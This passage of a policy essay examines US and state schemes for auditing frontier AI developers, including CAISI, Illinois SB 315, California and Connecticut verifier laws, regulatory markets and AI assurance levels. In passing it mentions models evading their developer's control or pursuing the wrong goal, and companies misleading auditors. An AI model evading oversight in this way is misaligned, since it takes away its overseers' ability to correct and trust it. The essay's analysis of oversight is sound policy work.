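Governments have to compete for staff with companies that offer high salaries and shares. Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up Anthropic shares and moved across the country to become CAISI's director in April 2026. He was forced out after four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Other experts may be reluctant to give up as much for a government job.

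CAISI's small budget adds to the problem. At $10 million a year, it is about a seventh of the commitments METR raised over six months in 2026. CAISI's staff have also had little job security. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* reports that nearly all of them were still on probation in early 2025, when the new administration suggested that agencies consider firing probationary employees. The center escaped those cuts.

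Burns' removal is also evidence of political direction. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Testing a former employer's models can create a real conflict of interest, but Burns had given up his shares, and officials could have kept him out of decisions about Anthropic.

His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the center has had no permanent director since. It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Some people think closer ties to the White House could bring the center more influence and money, but that wouldn't help outsiders judge its work unless it resumed publishing. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the data and sets national standards.

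The UK institute and CAISI also depend on developers' consent, which a developer has the most reason to withhold when it expects a bad result. So far, the major US frontier developers have agreed to take part in CAISI's reviews. But the Congressional Research Service warns that voluntary review leaves gaps if a developer declines, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

Two proposals in Congress would change CAISI's legal status and funding. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In November, Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped the House would pass AI legislation before the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027. The bill it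 describes would give the center $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget.

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would make review compulsory. Before releasing a model covered by the bill, a developer would have to let the NSA examine it and see how the company had trained and tested it. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and if the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. The deadline would prevent the agency from blocking a model indefinitely, but a dangerous model could be released if the agency had too few staff to finish its review in time.

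## Mandatory audits and licensed private verifiers

A government that lacks the staff to test every model can require developers to hire private specialists, whom it then supervises. Illinois, California and Connecticut each adopted part of this approach in 2026. Illinois requires the largest developers to undergo an audit, while California and Connecticut approve organizations to check AI systems but don't require anyone to use those organizations.

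### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) sets out a more ambitious version of the idea. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic, one of the companies that such a system would regulate. An earlier version, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), had the same three actors: governments, private regulators and "targets", the companies that build or use AI.

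Hadfield and Clark see two gaps in ordinary regulation. Lawmakers can't turn aims such as fairness into technical requirements quickly enough, so they leave the details to industry standards bodies. Most of the engineers on these bodies' committees work for the companies that will apply the standards. This caused little trouble when engineers standardized screw threads or made steam boilers safer, because everyone agreed on the goal. But people disagree about how a hiring tool should treat different groups, and voters can't remove a standards committee. The standards may not supply the details anyway. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a company must adopt objectives such as fairness and document its work toward them, but it decides for itself what fairness means.

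A regulatory market would divide the work as follows:

1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as no unjustified disadvantage for protected groups in hiring.
2. Private regulators apply for a license by showing that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Every company in the field must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but it can choose which one and can switch.
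4. The private regulator sets requirements for its clients, monitors them and, if the government authorizes it, collects fines.
5. The government measures the results and can restrict, suspend or revoke a license.

The private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because all would have to achieve the same outcome to keep their licenses. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition would attract investment in better tools, such as software that finds dangerous patterns in the data from self-driving cars. The government could also concentrate on supervising perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

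In one of their examples, which concerns biological weapons, the government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. An expert group would license companies whose work justifies high confidence that terrorists couldn't use a tested model to make certain toxins. The group would decide what counts as high confidence and refine that standard over time.

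A government can count car accidents and trace them to a particular regulator's clients, but it can't judge a red-teaming company by the number of biological attacks, because a year without an attack is consistent with both excellent and useless testing. The expert group would have to judge the company's methods instead of its results, which is closer to ordinary licensing.

### What verification organizations keep from this design

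An independent verification organization (IVO) is a private body, approved by a public authority, that checks AI systems against stated requirements. This model keeps the licensed private experts and the public supervision, but as Kalkar and colleagues describe it, an IVO cannot make rules or fine anyone. It produces evidence, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what to do with that evidence.

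Kalkar and colleagues' pooled fund would also stop IVOs from competing for clients, because an AI company could not switch to a cheaper or more lenient one.

Hadfield and Clark's market needs licensed verifiers and a requirement that developers hire them, but each enacted law lacks one of these. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor but doesn't license auditors. In California and Connecticut, which approve verifiers, hiring one is voluntary.

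### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois Senate Bill 315 on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois is the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and its annual audit requirement goes significantly beyond the other two laws.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

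From January 1, 2028, these developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an auditor every year to check their compliance. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover certain causes of such incidents, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Models that a developer uses only internally count too.

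The auditor needs experience working with people who understand frontier model safety. The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the audit's result. The developer still chooses the auditor. The act also doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would disqualify a firm.

Auditors get access to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can restrict note-taking and require them to read the material on-site. In their report, auditors must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any serious deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. They must also disclose their methods and conflicts of interest there.

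The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, whereas the White House accord requires no publication. The developer makes the redactions itself and must describe and justify them. The attorney general is also entitled only to a redacted version. However, another provision exempts unredacted reports from public records requests, which implies that officials may sometimes hold one.

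The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine would be at most 0.2% of that. The act doesn't give private citizens a new right to sue, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact.

The audit checks whether a developer did what the act and its own framework require. If the developer committed in its framework to test before each release whether the model can help with biological weapons, the auditor can check whether it ran the test. The act doesn't require the auditor to repeat the test or to decide whether the danger threshold was low enough. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one with a demanding framework. The audit would still be useful, because until now outsiders have rarely been able to find out whether companies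 follow their frameworks.

Auditors have little time to prepare. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimated that the 2028 start date left them roughly a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. About 13 months remain.

### Approved verifiers in California and Connecticut

California's Senate Bill 813 creates an official status for independent verification organizations (IVOs), but no developer or deployer has to hire one. The governor approved the bill on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and it takes effect on January 1, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs that show they have expertise, independence and documented methods. Working groups will help identify safety standards.

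The bill changed considerably before it was enacted. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes a January version that would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission. The enacted bill's title no longer mentions the commission. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version under which certification might have protected developers in civil lawsuits. Neither McNerney's office nor Kalkar and colleagues list such protection among the enacted law's provisions.

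A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the same agency by 2029. CIO Dive reports that it also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Customers can use the registry to see who is in the business, and designation under SB 813 is meant to help them identify which auditors are good.

Connecticut's House Bill 5222, passed in May 2026, sets up a pilot program in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to check AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Companies take part voluntarily. Kalkar and colleagues report that a company that passes can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, so it could cite the check in its defense.

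Other states are more cautious. Virginia has only ordered a study of whether IVOs would be useful. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would create a voluntary license and let each IVO choose which risks to assess.

### The federal proposals

Two proposals in Congress would combine mandatory audits with licensed private verifiers, which the states have kept separate. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large frontier developers to have an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department verify every six months that they are reducing catastrophic risks.

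Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026" in June. It also provides for checks twice a year by IVOs licensed by CAISI, the federal AI testing center. The draft would shield IVOs from lawsuits except for willful misconduct, and it would override some state laws on AI governance. Kalkar and colleagues don't list an override of state laws among the FRONTIER AI Act's provisions.

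In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the first proposal as introduced and the second as a draft. Any bill that hasn't become law when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.

Under Illinois' act, developers can comply by following a federal law if Illinois officials find that the federal rules on audits and incident reports are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal law could therefore spare developers a second audit without overriding the act. If Congress did override the act, it could replace the state audit with a weaker one.

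| Law or proposal | Who must undergo a check | Who does the check | Against what | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | A competent auditor the developer chooses; no license | The act's duties and the developer's own framework | Fines for skipping the audit or breaking the framework |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | IVOs the state designates | State law and safety standards | Official status for the verifier |
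| California AB 1405 | Nobody; auditors must register by 2029 | Registered auditors | Standards for auditors' own conduct | A public registry |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | Up to five IVOs the state approves | Risk standards the state sets | Evidentiary support in civil cases |
| FRONTIER AI Act (introduced) | Very large frontier developers, twice a year | IVOs with a Commerce Department license | Reduction of catastrophic risks | A compulsory federal check |
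| Great American AI Act (draft) | Developers of frontier models, twice a year | IVOs with a CAISI license | Catastrophic risks | Protection for IVOs from most lawsuits; override of some state laws |

The entry on state law and safety standards for SB 813 follows a definition in a committee analysis written for the California State Assembly before the final vote.

### What an audit examines and how far to trust it

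*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes a much wider audit than Illinois requires. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Several of the authors work for organizations that might do such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce.

The audit would cover four kinds of risk:

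- deliberate misuse, such as a cyberattack
- unintended behavior, from buggy code to a model that pursues the wrong goal
- theft of models or user data
- effects that emerge from wide use, such as addiction to AI or encouragement of self-harm

Auditors would examine a company's software, computing hardware and decision-making. They would need access to staff, model internals, training records and records of how the company divides its computing power.

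Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different levels of confidence, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lower levels, auditors can mainly describe the properties of one system. As the level rises, they take less of the company's information on trust and examine more of the organization.

Suppose a developer claims that it monitors every AI agent it runs internally. An auditor who relies on the company's list of agents can check whether the monitoring works for those agents. An auditor who can also inspect computing records may find agents missing from the list. If both auditors confirm the claim, the second auditor's confirmation is stronger evidence, even if their reports word it identically.

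| Level | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best that outside assessments of AI currently achieve | Proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the whole company | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More confidence than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

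A company determined to mislead its auditors could still succeed today. Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with records at its bank, but most of the evidence about a frontier model comes from its developer.

Audit findings can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each conclusion, so that the conclusion lapses automatically when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors would examine things that change slowly, such as governance, at regular intervals. New models and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would check for daily changes. Illinois requires only a yearly audit, so a developer could change an important safeguard a week after one audit and not be audited again for almost a year.

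### A school tutor built on a frontier model

Kalkar and colleagues illustrate their system with an AI tutor that an education company built on a frontier model. None of the enacted laws would require a check of this tutor. In the proposed system, lawmakers would first have to decide whether such products need a check. A tutor collects sensitive data and works with children, who are less able than adults to challenge it, but the company's own tests or existing education rules might be enough.

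If the tutor needs an independent check, a selection committee, not the education company, assigns an IVO with recognized competence in AI, education and the necessary methods.

Before testing, the IVO writes a plan that specifies the version of the tutor, its intended use, the pupils it affects and the evidence required. The model's developer has information about training and known failures, while the education company and the schools have records of lessons, complaints and teachers' interventions. If either company refuses to provide something, an arbitrator decides whether the IVO needs it.

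A suitable audit plan for an AI mathematics tutor might cover how often the tutor teaches a wrong method, whether it reveals one pupil's data to another, and whether teachers notice its mistakes. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to examine accessibility and effects on daily work as well as accuracy, partly through tests in real settings. A blind pupil who uses a screen reader could find a fault that never appears in a test of the language model alone.

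The education company and the body that oversees IVOs receive the full report, which shows how the model performs in lessons but doesn't reveal the developer's trade secrets. The model's developer gets the findings that concern its model, without the education company's confidential information. Schools, teachers and parents can read a public statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits. If the IVO finds a serious fault, the education company can dispute the finding before a separate panel of experts or correct the fault. After a correction, the IVO retests the tutor for the original fault and any new ones.

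The IVO's finding applies only to this version and this use. If the tutor passes for mathematics lessons with 14-year-olds and a teacher in the room, that doesn't show it is safe for eight-year-olds alone at home, who may not recognize a wrong answer. It is even weaker evidence that the same language model is safe in a counseling app, where it might give a distressed child bad advice. What counts as acceptable can also vary with the law or school system.

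A review also covers only the version tested, so frequent releases could make the system expensive. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a new model about every two months. If the education company adopted each one, it would need about five reviews in a ten-month school year. It could keep one tested version for the whole year, but its pupils would miss any safety improvements in the newer models.

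### Lenient verifiers

Verifiers that compete for clients may attract them by being easy to satisfy. Hadfield and Clark answer that a lenient verifier would lose its license and that its competitors would have a reason to expose it. They acknowledge that this works only if the government is willing to revoke licenses and has the money and technical staff to find out when it should.

They cite the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before 2008, which had no formal government oversight and were legally protected from claims over their errors. They also cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Before the crashes, US aviation regulators relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and government inspectors warned repeatedly that oversight was inadequate. The Great American AI Act draft would give IVOs legal protection similar to what the rating agencies had. One argument for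 this is that no small verifier could pay for a billion-dollar disaster. But the protection would remove one penalty for careless work, so CAISI would have to supervise IVOs more closely.

There are also very few frontier developers. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three companies can't sustain competition among regulators, because each regulator needs several clients. A regulator that got a third of its income from one developer could hardly afford to lose that client.

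Assigning verifiers to developers avoids this problem but doesn't prevent careless work, so Kalkar and colleagues would also have the oversight body inspect a mix of random cases, high-stakes cases and cases that drew credible complaints. An IVO with serious or repeated faults would get no new assignments during a review. IVOs also couldn't sell advice to the companies they check. Illinois chose not to assign auditors or inspect them, so it relies mainly on its conflict-of-interest rules and on readers of the published reports.

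### Unproven test methods

Licensing a verifier can make its tests look official even when they don't measure what they are supposed to. Kalkar and colleagues compare the problem with forensic science, where a skilled examiner can perfectly apply a method that nobody has shown to work. US nuclear regulators, by contrast, expect companies to compare their computer models of reactor accidents with experimental data.

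Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese technical standard that requires a generative AI service to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The standard is precise and easy to check, but they note that its effect on the quality and cost of AI services is unknown. A high refusal rate on known questions also doesn't show how the service would respond to a clever new one.

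Kalkar and colleagues would start with requirements that evaluators can already verify and add others as methods improve. An IVO would have to disclose when no reliable method exists for answering a question. Checking a company's conduct requires less new science than testing a model's behavior. An auditor can establish that a promised test took place, that a senior manager saw the result, or that a safeguard was switched on, even if experts disagree about what the test proves.

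This is a good reason to start with process audits such as Illinois', as long as readers don't mistake them for proof of safety. A test that nobody has validated is a weak basis for blocking a release or protecting a company in court.

### Legal protection for a weak check

Connecticut's offer of evidentiary support gives companies a reason to volunteer. Without some benefit, a business might not pay for a report that could reveal embarrassing faults. But companies might look for the easiest check that earns the benefit, and an injured person would then have to overcome an official-looking certificate in court.

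Suppose the AI tutor passes an accuracy check and later reveals pupils' private messages. A careful court would ask which version the IVO tested, whether the test covered privacy and whether the company had fixed the faults it knew about. If the court instead treated "verified" as a general sign of care, it would credit the company for passing a test unrelated to the leak.

Connecticut's design has some safeguards. The state approves the IVOs and sets the risk standards, so companies can't just choose a lenient verifier that uses its own definition of safety. Evidence is also weaker than immunity, because the other side can challenge it. How much the offer helps companies will depend on how courts treat the evidence.

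The protection would be easier to justify if it covered only the use, version and risk that the IVO tested. A company would then have a reason to order a thorough check, because a narrow one would give it little protection. Illinois avoids the problem by offering no such protection for its audit, which it can do only because the audit is compulsory.

### Catastrophic risks and everyday harms

Illinois and both federal proposals focus on catastrophic risks from frontier models. A hiring tool that rejects people unfairly falls outside the Illinois definition of such risks, no matter how many people it affects. Kalkar and colleagues fear that money, methods and training will go to evaluators who can answer frontier developers' questions, leaving schools, hospitals and employers with nobody to answer their own. The pool of qualified evaluators is already small and overlaps heavily with developers'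 staff. When the Illinois audits start in 2028, frontier developers will be able to pay more for the available experts than a school district can.

Supporters of a narrow start can reply that a catastrophe may be irreversible, and that the few companies able to cause one are easier to identify than millions of deployers. Discrimination and privacy laws already address many everyday harms, even if enforcement is weak. Checking every AI product independently would also waste scarce evaluators on harmless uses. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which respondents found IVOs useful mainly where the possible harm was severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight fell short.

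Those replies support making checks compulsory for frontier developers first, but not designing every license, method and training program around those developers. Connecticut's pilot checks whole AI systems against state standards, so it could cover an AI tutor or a hiring tool. But because the pilot is voluntary, the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to take part.
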